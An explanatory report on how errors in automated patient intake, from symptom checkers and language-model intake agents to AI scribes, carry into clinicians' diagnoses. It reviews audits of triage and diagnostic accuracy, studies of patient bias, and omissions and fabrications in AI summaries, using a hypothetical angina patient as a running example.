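# How errors in automated patient intake propagate into clinician decisions

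## What automated intake does and where its output goes

Automated intake software questions patients before a clinician does. Patients usually answer on a phone, tablet or computer between booking a visit and attending it. The software then sends the clinician an intake report, which may include a summary of the answers, the full exchange, a list of possible diagnoses or a rating of how urgent the case is. Clinics adopt these tools to save time in the visit and to get a fuller history than a hurried clinician would take. The tools also make mistakes, and whether a mistake affects the diagnosis depends on which parts of the report the clinician reads and believes, and which questions they ask the patient again.

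### One patient from first question to diagnosis

A hypothetical 62-year-old woman has felt a burning pressure behind her breastbone in the evenings for three weeks. She books a visit and types "heartburn" as the reason. She actually has angina, pain that occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood. It comes on in the evening because she walks the dog uphill after dinner.

Errors can first enter through the questions. Older tools follow a script, while newer ones choose each question based on the answers so far. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the newer tools, AMIE, in a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE is a Google system built on a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own). It keeps a running summary of the case, a working list of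 diagnoses and a list of gaps in the information, and uses these to generate its next question. This works well when the working list is right. If "heartburn" has put acid reflux at the top, AMIE may ask about meals, antacids and lying flat, but never ask the question that matters, which is what the patient is doing when the pain starts. The dog walk is then missing information, meaning a relevant fact that the intake never asked for or the summary left out.

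Next, she types that the pain starts "after dinner", which is true but misleading. Other patients misread a question, forget a drug or guess at a date. Some withhold information, though automated intake can prevent some omissions that would occur in a face-to-face interview. *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, a 2000 review by the Harvard physician Warner Slack, cites a study in which patients in treatment for alcoholism found it easier to report heavy drinking to a computer than to a psychiatrist.

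Before AMIE offers any diagnosis, it summarises the case back to the patient and invites corrections. This gives the patient a chance to spot a false statement, but it does little to catch an omission. The woman, for example, would read "burning chest pain after dinner for three weeks" and agree. A clinic also can't count on the patient to spot every false statement. In the Boston study, a doctor watching the chat corrected a statement that put a past operation in the future, but an ordinary clinic would have nobody watching.

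The written summary for the doctor can introduce new errors. For example, it might say "no pain on exertion" when the subject never came up. A statement that nothing in the source supports is a fabrication, often called a hallucination. This one is worse than a gap because it gives the doctor a reason not to ask about the pain.

The software may use the same material to produce a list of diagnoses, such as reflux, gastritis and gallstones, and an urgency level, such as a routine visit next week. Earlier errors carry over into both, and either can also be wrong even when the history is complete.

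The doctor may then read the report, though some of the doctors in Boston had no chance to before the visit. A careful reader may notice that it contains nothing about exertion. The doctor then interviews the patient, and one question about what she is doing when the pain starts would correct the error. If the doctor instead asks whether antacids help, and she answers "a little", the error goes uncaught and becomes the diagnosis.

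### From paper forms to language models

Doctors have long wanted the patient's history before the visit. *The Cornell Medical Index* (Brodman and Erdmann, 1949) described a form that patients filled in before the interview to collect the facts "without expenditure of the physician's time". Brodman later described it as four pages long, with 195 questions in informal language. The form was also meant, Brodman wrote, to give the doctor material for a tentative diagnosis before meeting the patient, which was promoted as a benefit in 1949 but now worries people about intake.

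Slack notes that a paper form cannot clarify a question or let the patient qualify an answer, and that people skip items or lose a page. Computer interviews addressed some of these problems. *A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966) describes one that showed questions about allergy on a cathode-ray screen. The patient pressed one of four keys, each answer determined what came next, and the machine printed the significant responses as phrases for immediate use. Slack reports that patients gave it more relevant information than they had given their doctors. But even with branching, patients could answer only questions written in advance. When a later program asked hospital employees whether they had sometimes wanted to tell the computer more than it asked, about half said yes, though this doesn't show whether the information they left out mattered medically.

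The second generation of intake tools also draws inferences from patients' answers. Brodman, van Woerkom and colleagues (1959) had already set out to show, in *Interpretation of Symptoms with a Data-Processing Machine*, that a machine could draw correct diagnoses from symptoms, against the view that doctors do this largely by intuition. Symptom checkers later let patients enter their complaints and get back possible diagnoses or advice on where to seek care. Rule-based versions follow decision trees that experts wrote. Statistical versions score each disease by how well the answers fit it and how common it is.

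Rule-based programs are still used to take clinical histories. CLEOS, a tablet program used by patients with acute chest pain, among others, has more than 17,000 decision nodes and asks mostly yes/no and multiple-choice questions. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* (2026) mentions an earlier comparison of CLEOS histories with those taken by doctors. Agreement was high on risk factors such as diabetes, but only low to moderate on the character of the pain, such as whether it spread to the arm or eased with rest. The comparison doesn't show which history was right. But relief with rest is the kind of fact that would have distinguished angina from heartburn in the woman above, and a patient's answer about it seems to depend a good deal on who or what is asking.

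Histories taken by doctors are not a safe standard either. In *Underutilization of information and knowledge in everyday medical practice*, Zakim, Braun and colleagues (2008) compared the histories that doctors and a computer took from 45 hospital patients. They argue that medical histories are typically incomplete and inaccurate, and that computers can take fuller ones. A fair test of automated intake compares it with the histories that clinics actually get. For decades few clinics used automated intake, and *The Role of Health Kiosks in 2009* found that few computer interviews had become part of routine care.

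The third generation uses language models. The patient now types or talks freely, and the software composes both its questions and its summary. PCP-Bot interviews patients by voice and writes a summary for the coming visit. In *PCP-Bot*, Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on simulated cases. Vanderbilt Health has an assistant that asks patients for missing details when they write to the clinic; patients can edit its draft or send their own wording unchanged. Free conversation gives the woman a chance to mention the dog. But the clinic can no longer inspect every question beforehand, as it could with a decision tree, because the software composes questions during the conversation. Fabrication is also a larger risk, because a language model writes new sentences, some of which may be false, instead of printing phrases that somebody wrote for each answer.

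### Who uses it in 2026

The most reliable figures come from England, where every general practice has had to keep its online consultation platform open during core hours since October 2025 (Digital Health, *Online GP consultation submissions rise to 6.5m a month*, 2025). In March 2026, NHS England (2026) counted 83 million online requests over the previous 12 months. February's total was up 85% on a year earlier, or 53.4% after adjusting for the change in coverage. By July, practices were receiving 9.5 million submissions a month, 6.1 million of them clinical, although three suppliers had provided only partial data (NHS England, *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026*, 2026). These figures are evidence that patients now commonly write to their practice first, but they do not separate plain forms from software that interviews patients or rates urgency,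 so they cannot be used to count patients interviewed by AI.

The US evidence is closer to a list of adopters. Penn Medicine is adding intake agents from K Health to its virtual primary care service, according to MedCity News' *Why Penn Medicine Is Deploying AI Agents for Patient Intake* (2026). K Health's co-founder, Ran Shaul, also names Cedars-Sinai, Mayo Clinic, Mass General Brigham and Hartford HealthCare as users. HealthTech (2026) reported that Hartford was on track to invite more than a million adults to try its own chatbot by the end of 2026, and that the patient's care team can receive those conversations. The figure counts invitations, so the number of users may be lower. The evidence for AMIE comes from a trial with 100 patients. In October, Google announced the trial's publication in *The Lancet* (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician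 relationships*).

Many more people consult a chatbot about their health on their own. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had done so in the past year. A survey by West Health (2026) and Gallup put the share at one in four adults, more than half of whom used AI before or after seeing a doctor. This use falls outside automated intake because the chatbot's output reaches the clinician only through the patient. But a patient who has discussed a problem with a chatbot may arrive with the chatbot's account of it.

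### Four things a clinician may receive

Products differ in what they send to clinicians. The Boston doctors got the transcript and a summary, with the possible diagnoses included. K Health's agents send a structured summary to the software the clinician already uses.

A **transcript** is the full exchange between the patient and the intake system. Its errors are questions the system never asked and answers the patient got wrong. It takes the longest to read of the four outputs, but it is the only one that lets a doctor confirm that a question, such as one about exertion, was never asked.

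A **summary** can drop a fact, add one or alter one, as when "sometimes" becomes "always". If a summary doesn't mention a symptom such as pain on exertion, a clinician can't tell from the text whether the patient denied the symptom, the software left it out, or the question never came up. In simulated cases by Ananda Rao and colleagues, clinicians tended to rate longer summaries as more useful and more comprehensive. These ratings measure how a summary reads, so a fluent fabrication could score well.

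A **differential list** ranks the diagnoses that could explain the symptoms. The right diagnosis may be absent, or so far down that nobody considers it. A doctor can check a summary line by line against the transcript, but has to work through the case again to check a differential list.

An **urgency level** is the result of triage, which is deciding how soon a patient needs care and from whom. The dangerous error is under-triage, which is rating a case as less urgent than it is. Rating a case as more urgent than it is uses up appointments that sicker people need. An urgency level can take effect before any clinician has looked at the case. Penn Medicine hopes its agents will identify simple needs, such as a prescription refill, and speed them through, which is sensible as long as the need really is simple. The woman with angina waits a week because she was rated routine. On its own, an urgency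 level is a single word or colour, without the evidence someone would need to see that it is wrong.

### Names for the clinician's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. For example, a doctor sees "reflux" at the top of the intake tool's list and prescribes an acid blocker, without taking the history they would have taken if the page had been blank.

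Anchoring is the influence of a first piece of information on later judgement, whatever its source. A receptionist's note reading "heartburn" could steer a doctor just as the software's output could. Anchoring and automation bias overlap in practice but call for different remedies. Warning doctors that the software is often wrong addresses automation bias, but may not change a first impression they have already formed.

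In a commission error, the clinician accepts a wrong suggestion from the software, as when the doctor settles on reflux because the software suggested it. In an omission error, the clinician rejects or overlooks a correct one. Suppose angina had been third on the list and the doctor passed over it because the patient was a cheerful woman who eats late. (Elsewhere in research on automation, "omission error" means missing a problem because the computer raised no alarm.) Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, relate both errors to automation bias. The link is plain for commission errors but less obvious for omission errors, in which the doctor trusted the computer too little.

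The number of these errors also depends on how researchers define them. Doctors in that experiment could write up to three diagnoses per case, and Harada and colleagues scored a commission error only when every diagnosis written was a wrong one from the software's list. This rule misses some of the software's influence, because it doesn't count a case in which a doctor copied two wrong suggestions and added a wrong idea of his own. It can also count errors the software did not cause, because a doctor may reach the same wrong diagnosis without a list.

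Neither term covers a doctor who reasons well from a faulty history. If the report omits the dog walk and the doctor infers reflux from what is left, the inference may be sound. Trusting the software's suggestions less would not help this patient, because someone would still have to find the missing fact.

### Why it matters that intake comes first

A doctor who asks a colleague or a computer for a second opinion has usually formed a view already. If the advice is wrong, it conflicts with that view, which gives the doctor a reason to look again. An intake report arrives before the doctor has formed a view, so an error in it creates no such conflict.

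The intake report also shapes which questions the doctor asks. After reading "reflux", the doctor asks about late meals, lying flat and antacids, and the woman's truthful answers all fit. Her answers seem to confirm the report independently, but the doctor chose the questions because of it. The same thing may already have happened during intake, if the software based its questions on its own early hypotheses.

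Shaul compares K Health's agent to a medical resident, who takes the history and presents the case to a senior physician for the final decision. The comparison is fair on timing, but a senior physician can ask the resident whether a patient's pain comes on with effort, and send the resident back to find out. A doctor reading a summary on a screen can do neither, and without the transcript cannot tell whether the agent asked.

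The doctor can still ask the patient, but this takes up time that intake is supposed to save. Mitchell Schnall, a senior vice president at Penn Medicine, told MedCity News that the health system expects doctors to spend less of the visit gathering information and more of it discussing how to manage the problem. That is a benefit, but it also leaves the doctor less time to hear details that intake missed.

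## How often symptom checkers and chatbots get the patient's problem wrong

How much a doctor needs to ask again depends on how often the software is wrong. Published error rates range from about 5% to nearly 90%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers set up the test. Language models do well when given a complete written case, but much worse when an ordinary person has to describe the problem, as happens in automated intake. Nearly all of these figures come from tools that advise patients directly, so they apply to intake only for the tasks the two share: asking questions, listing diagnoses and setting an urgency level.

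### How an accuracy audit works

An audit starts with vignettes, which are written patient cases. For the woman with angina, a doctor might write a paragraph giving her age, the three weeks of burning pain and the uphill walk after dinner. The doctor would also record the right level of urgency and the reference diagnosis, which the audit treats as correct. A tester then enters the case, answers the software's questions from the paragraph and notes the result. In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, by Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), a researcher without clinical training ran 50 vignettes through each symptom checker.

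Using the same vignettes makes products comparable, but the vignette already includes the walk because the doctor who wrote it knew that exertion mattered. The audit therefore can't measure how often real patients fail to mention it, and a tester reading from a page is unlikely to guess at a date or forget a drug. Vignettes can also make software look worse than it is, because the tester has no answer if the software asks a good question that the vignette doesn't cover.

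Researchers usually score diagnoses by position. Top-1 scoring counts a case as right only if the reference diagnosis is first on the differential list, while top-3 scoring accepts it anywhere in the first three. If the reference diagnosis is angina, a list of reflux, gastritis and angina fails under top-1 and passes under top-3. Ceney and colleagues counted how often the correct diagnosis came first, in the top five, and anywhere on the list. Looser rules rely more on the doctor reading down the list. Scoring by position also treats all misses alike, even though putting reflux ahead of angina could kill a patient and putting gastritis ahead of reflux does little harm.

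For triage, researchers compare the software's urgency level with the one that doctors or guidelines would choose. A single accuracy percentage doesn't show whether the software overestimated or underestimated urgency. If a third of the vignettes are emergencies, an app that sends everybody to hospital will score 100% on emergencies and 33% overall. Accuracy also depends on how many urgency levels an app offers. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a follow-up to the best-known early audit, covers 22 apps. Five of them, including K Health's, offered only "emergency" and "not an emergency", so they could never correctly tell a patient to stay at home. Most of the apps also couldn't take every case, some because they served only adults or only children, so the follow-up includes 796 triage results out of a possible 990.

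### Symptom checkers since 2015

Semigran and colleagues published that early audit in *The BMJ* in July 2015. They ran 45 vignettes through 23 free symptom checkers. The correct diagnosis came first 34% of the time and appeared in the top 20 58% of the time, according to the summary in I.M. Matters (2015). Triage advice was right in 57% of evaluations. It was right for 80% of emergencies, 55% of problems that needed a doctor less urgently and 33% of those that needed only self-care, according to the medical news site the limbic. The apps were therefore cautious, but they still rated about one emergency in five as less urgent.

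Many later audits did not agree on a figure. The introduction to *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers*, a systematic review by Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues (2023), called the evidence inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that accuracy varies widely. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies selected from 1,549 screened, found that symptom checkers chose the right level of care in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases. The range was 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for people without medical training, working unaided.

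An average for symptom checkers would be almost no guide to any one product, so a clinic needs figures for the one it is buying. It also needs to know how well unaided people score, because patients without software use their own judgement to decide when to seek care. Even a tool that is right only 60% of the time may do no worse than they do.

### Chatbots alone and chatbots with people

None of those scores measures what happens when a person with no training has to supply the facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised experiment. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors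 then listed the conditions that could explain each case.

Bean and colleagues had 1,298 adults in the UK each play the patient in one or two scenarios between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

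Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. With or without a chatbot, people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

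During the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, far less often than when they were given the full text. Users often left out relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of it, though in seven of those 16 the user mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the same bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

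Some of the chatbot's correct suggestions also never reached the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

In automated intake the patient doesn't have to make that choice, because the list goes to a clinician. The fall from about 95% to about 69% when the facts had to come from a person is still relevant, but it may overstate the problem for intake. The models working alone were asked directly to name conditions, while a user might ask only whether to go to hospital. The chatbots also left users to decide what to tell them, whereas an intake tool is designed mainly to ask questions. All three models are from 2024. Newer models know more medicine, but Bean and colleagues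 doubt that this alone will help real users much, and nobody has repeated the experiment at this scale with a current model.

Having another language model play the patient is a cheaper way to test such tools, and Bean and colleagues tried it with the same ten scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to the human scores. This is a reason to be cautious about the good results of intake tools such as PCP-Bot, which so far come from simulated cases.

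*AI in primary care* (Payne, Bean and colleagues, 2026), a later commentary by three of the researchers behind the experiment, argues that language models should work as secretaries and not as physicians. It describes the models as useful for organising known information but risky for interpreting it. Automated intake looks like secretarial work, but deciding which question to ask next already requires interpretation.

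### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for health questions, starting two days after OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios across 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced barriers to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. These four factors gave 16 combinations for each of the 60 vignettes, and 960 responses in all.

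ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had set one correct level for half the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. Where only one level was correct, ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent cases. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health sent nobody with a minor problem to the emergency department but told 64% of the patients who needed only rest to do something more, such as book an appointment.

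Test results and vital signs raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% in those cases. The lower figure is the better guide to accuracy at intake, since most patients answering questions at home don't have this information to enter.

The relative's reassuring remark had a narrower effect than some summaries suggest. It made no significant difference in vignettes with one right answer. In borderline cases, the share of responses that moved to a different urgency level rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when the remark was included. But only 21 of the 40 recorded shifts were toward less urgent care, and just three of 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest level the doctors considered safe. The remark made ChatGPT Health less consistent, but there is little evidence that it made the advice dangerous. The effect still matters for intake because patients often pass on such remarks ("my husband says it's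 just indigestion").

The 51.6% error rate drew most of the criticism, and it is less reliable than it looks. The journal's referees pointed out that it rests on four vignettes covering two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. One referee added that the 960 responses weren't 960 independent tests, because most of the variations barely changed the output. In response, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. They concluded that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how the illness will progress.

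OpenAI objected to the test's format, which allowed no follow-up questions and required a single letter as the answer. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted the limitation but argued that their tidy vignettes probably made the product look better than it would in practice, since real patients leave things out. That is reasonable, but a chatbot can also ask a real patient for the missing information.

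In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the test format affects triage results. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested six other models on the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both.

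| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One of four letters | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The overall scores hardly change, while the emergency figure triples. However, every free-text answer counted as a miss with patient-style wording advised the patient to get seen the same day. The scale had no same-day level, so the scorers put this advice under "24 to 48 hours". Most of the free-text answers also set conditions, such as going to the emergency department if blood sugar was above a certain reading, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. A doctor who checked some of the answers didn't agree that the patient in the asthma case had to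 go to the emergency department.

So 51.6% is not a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, and nobody has a good one. But the criticism of forcing the chatbot to answer with a letter applies less to intake tools than to consumer chatbots, because an intake tool that files an urgency level has to pick one. That level leaves out the conditions and questions that made the chatbot's free-text answers defensible.

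The confidence these models state is little help to staff deciding which cases to check first. ChatGPT Health's average stated confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and even that small gap seems to reflect which cases were easy. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 emergencies that the chatbots rated too low, all with high confidence.

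No comparable audit of GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 appears to have been published by early December 2026. The newest models named in these studies are from the GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 generation, and older scores probably understate current models' medical knowledge. Even a score for the right model may not apply to the product a clinic buys. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) describes a comparison of GPT-5.3's answers to the same health questions through ordinary ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and the developer API. Each can surround the model with different instructions, tools and safeguards, and an intake company adds its own.

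### Patients who already have a theory

Many patients, like the woman who typed "heartburn", already have a diagnosis in mind when they reach the first question. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated what happens when such a patient sticks to that diagnosis. The study used 1,273 multiple-choice cases based on the US medical licensing exam, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. GPT-4o-Mini picked the most misleading wrong answer and then played a patient who believed it. This patient stressed the facts that fitted and played down the others, but didn't withhold them. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test chose an answer.

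All six models were less accurate than with a neutral patient. Accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro (from 72.8% to 65.8%), 8.5 for GPT-4o (from 82.3% to 73.8%), and between 19.5 and 25.8 for GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 39.0 points, from 64.0% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

Depending on the model, 46.7% to 81.0% of wrong answers matched the patient's belief, compared with the one third that Zuo and colleagues expected by chance. That baseline is probably too low, because the patient believed the most tempting wrong answer, which models would presumably have chosen in more than a third of their errors even if the patient hadn't suggested it. The study gives no comparable figure for neutral patients, so the drop in accuracy is the more reliable result. But that drop was measured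 with an extreme patient, who states a wrong diagnosis at the start and never wavers.

Newer designs may be less affected. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), fell only from 87.2% with neutral patients to 85.1% with biased ones. Zuo and colleagues then had o1-mini give the final answer after reading conversations that the other six models had held with the biased patients. It was right in 63.7% to 75.5% of cases, compared with 85.1% when it held the conversation itself. The gap was smaller with neutral patients, where it was right in 77.8% to 85.2% of cases, compared with 87.2%.

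Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an error pass from the intake conversation to whoever reads the transcript. The reader, o1-mini, was good, and the patient had the same facts to give each time. Some of the harm was already in the transcript, probably because the weaker models had followed the patient's theory in their questions and replies. A doctor who reads an intake transcript is in much the same position, except that the doctor can still ask the patient questions.

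### Typos, slang and tone

The way patients write can also change the advice when the medical facts stay the same. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered the style of posts from a medical forum on Reddit and questions from fictional cancer patients, adding typos, extra spaces, capitals, hesitant phrasing, or slang and dramatic language. They also swapped or removed the patient's gender where it was medically irrelevant. They then asked GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

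Language models can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers counted only the changes beyond that background rate. Advice about managing at home flipped about 7 percentage points more often. Switches toward staying at home rose by about 5 points, and switches that contradicted the clinicians' answers rose by about 4. (The 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage that MIT News reported in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* counts flips in both directions.) Colourful language had the largest effect, increasing flips by nearly 13 points. Typos alone increased flips by about 7 points but did not clearly shift the advice toward staying at home overall.

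Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so an ordinary audit that relied on that single score would have missed the problem. After most of the changes, the models also wrongly advised women against seeing a clinician more often than they did men.

A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B with ten physicians. On the original wording, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's score by about 10 points. These models mostly erred toward recommending too much care, and rewording made that worse, whereas the models in the 2025 study had drifted toward too little. A clinic can therefore expect the advice to shift with a patient's style, but it won't know in which direction.

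The physicians looked much steadier, partly because the method kept only the cases where their majority view did not change after the rewording. On those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o lost 3.6, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. MedGemma-27B, the most stable model, lost only 1.3 points, so sensitivity to style varies among language models. It was also the least accurate of the five to begin with, so a clinic choosing on accuracy alone would have passed it over.

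### From a wrong output to a wrong decision

An intake tool's error rate doesn't determine how often the clinic gets the diagnosis wrong, because doctors catch some errors more easily than others. Suppose two tools each put the wrong diagnosis first in 20 of 100 cases. One makes odd mistakes, such as malaria in a patient who has never travelled, and doctors reject 18 of the 20. The other makes plausible mistakes, such as reflux in a woman with angina, and doctors reject only ten. The second tool leads to five times as many wrong diagnoses, though both score the same in an audit. An audit of the software also can't show which of those patients a doctor would have misdiagnosed without it.

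Mistakes that match the patient's own theory of what is wrong are likely to be among the hardest to catch, because the patient will probably repeat the theory during the visit and seem to confirm the report.

A correct output doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. Bean's participants dropped many of the right conditions that the chatbots had mentioned. Doctors are better placed to recognise a good suggestion, but they can overlook one too. The form of the report may matter as much as its accuracy. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how clinicians and language models judged the same cases in different formats. Summaries written by a language model changed the clinicians' treatment decisions but not the models'. An auditor who ran the software on both the full case and the summary could therefore get the same answer and miss a change that leads the doctor to treat the patient differently.

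## Errors added when answers become a summary

Software that summarizes a patient's intake answers can give the doctor a wrong history even when the patient answered every question well. Researchers have measured how often summaries contain errors, but mostly using summaries of doctors' notes, hospital records and recorded consultations. Only a few small studies start from an intake interview. Nearly all of the studies found summaries that left out information. Fabrication rates vary so much that a clinic can't use one without knowing what the researchers counted.

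### One patient's answers, damaged in five ways

The following answers are invented. They come from the woman with angina, who this time gets a better interview and mentions the dog:

> I've had a burning feeling in my chest a few evenings a week for about three weeks. It comes on when I walk the dog uphill after dinner and goes away when I stop. It may have gone into my jaw once, but I'm not sure. I think it's acid reflux.

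The software never asked her about breathlessness. Any of the sentences below could appear in a fluent summary of what she typed.

| Error | Sentence in the summary | What she typed | Can a reader detect it from the summary alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "Burning chest pain after dinner." | It comes on uphill and stops when she stops | Sometimes, by noticing the gap |
| Fabrication | "Denies shortness of breath." | Nothing | Rarely |
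| Changed severity or timing | "Symptoms for three months." | About three weeks | Only if another line contradicts it |
| Lost uncertainty | "Pain spreads to the jaw." | Maybe, once | No |
| Patient's theory recorded as a finding | "History of acid reflux." | "I think it's acid reflux" | Sometimes, by asking who diagnosed it |

The false denial is harder to catch than the gap because a correct summary would read the same if the software had asked and she had said no. The wrong duration matters because doctors worry more about chest pain that began recently. Leaving out her doubt about the jaw pain happens to point the doctor toward the heart. If she had been unsure whether antacids helped, leaving out that doubt would have pointed the doctor toward reflux.

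Some fabrications are easy to recognise. An intake chat can't physically examine a patient, so an examination finding in its report must be a mistake. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports the same error in notes by AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the record. Two of the three commercial scribes tested recorded physical examinations after telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said aloud that they couldn't examine the patient, but the note still included an examination section describing the rash.

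Other fabrications look ordinary. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found invented drug use in a medical letter.

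An AI scribe can reverse the meaning of a test result by leaving out one word. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog behind *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), began its research after patients reported errors in their records. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a scribe left out "null" from one patient's result of "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis.

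### Counts from emergency notes and hospital records

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco and told it to add nothing that wasn't in the notes. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary against its source. They found fabrications in 42% of summaries, missing information in 47% and inaccurate facts in 10%, while 33% had none of these errors.

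Those figures need interpreting before anyone applies them to intake, because the hospital had blanked out identifying details in the notes and GPT-4 produced 15 of the fabrications by filling in the blanks. Many others were invented follow-up arrangements, such as a specialist appointment that nobody had made. Leaving out the redaction and follow-up errors raises the share of error-free summaries to 47%. A senior emergency doctor scored each error for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. The worst error, scored 6, was a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke" in a patient who had migraine. GPT-4 had added it where text had been redacted, and a normal intake transcript wouldn't have such gaps.

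Most of the fabrications were in the plan or in a section for other events during the stay, and an intake report usually has neither. Only one of the 48 fabrications that Williams and colleagues categorised was an invented symptom. The omissions are more relevant to intake, because 10% of the summaries left out part of the patient's account of the problem. One left out the fact that a patient's chest pain had become constant, unlike before, which is the sort of detail a doctor wants from an intake report.

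The 42% figure therefore probably overstates how often the same model would fabricate when summarising an intake chat. The omission rate could be too high or too low. In an emergency note, a doctor has already decided what matters and organised the information, whereas a patient may mention an important detail in the middle of unrelated remarks.

Newer models seem to invent less than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. In a ten-week Stanford pilot, 11 hospital doctors received nightly draft summaries from a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, TechTarget reported. Missing information was the most common problem, at 25%, followed by factual mistakes at 20%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Made-up content was much rarer, at 2%. Some of the missing items were events that happened after the software wrote the draft, or test results stored outside the notes, so a better model alone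 wouldn't have fixed these omissions.

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected free-text feedback from ten physicians on a summary tool built into Epic, a widely used medical record system. The feedback covered 147 summaries of real patients' records. The physicians praised the tool in 71 comments, reported missing information in 46 and reported fabricated or erroneous information in five. These counts don't measure error rates, because the physicians wrote down only what they happened to notice. The tool could handle only a few thousand words at a time, which probably caused some of the omissions.

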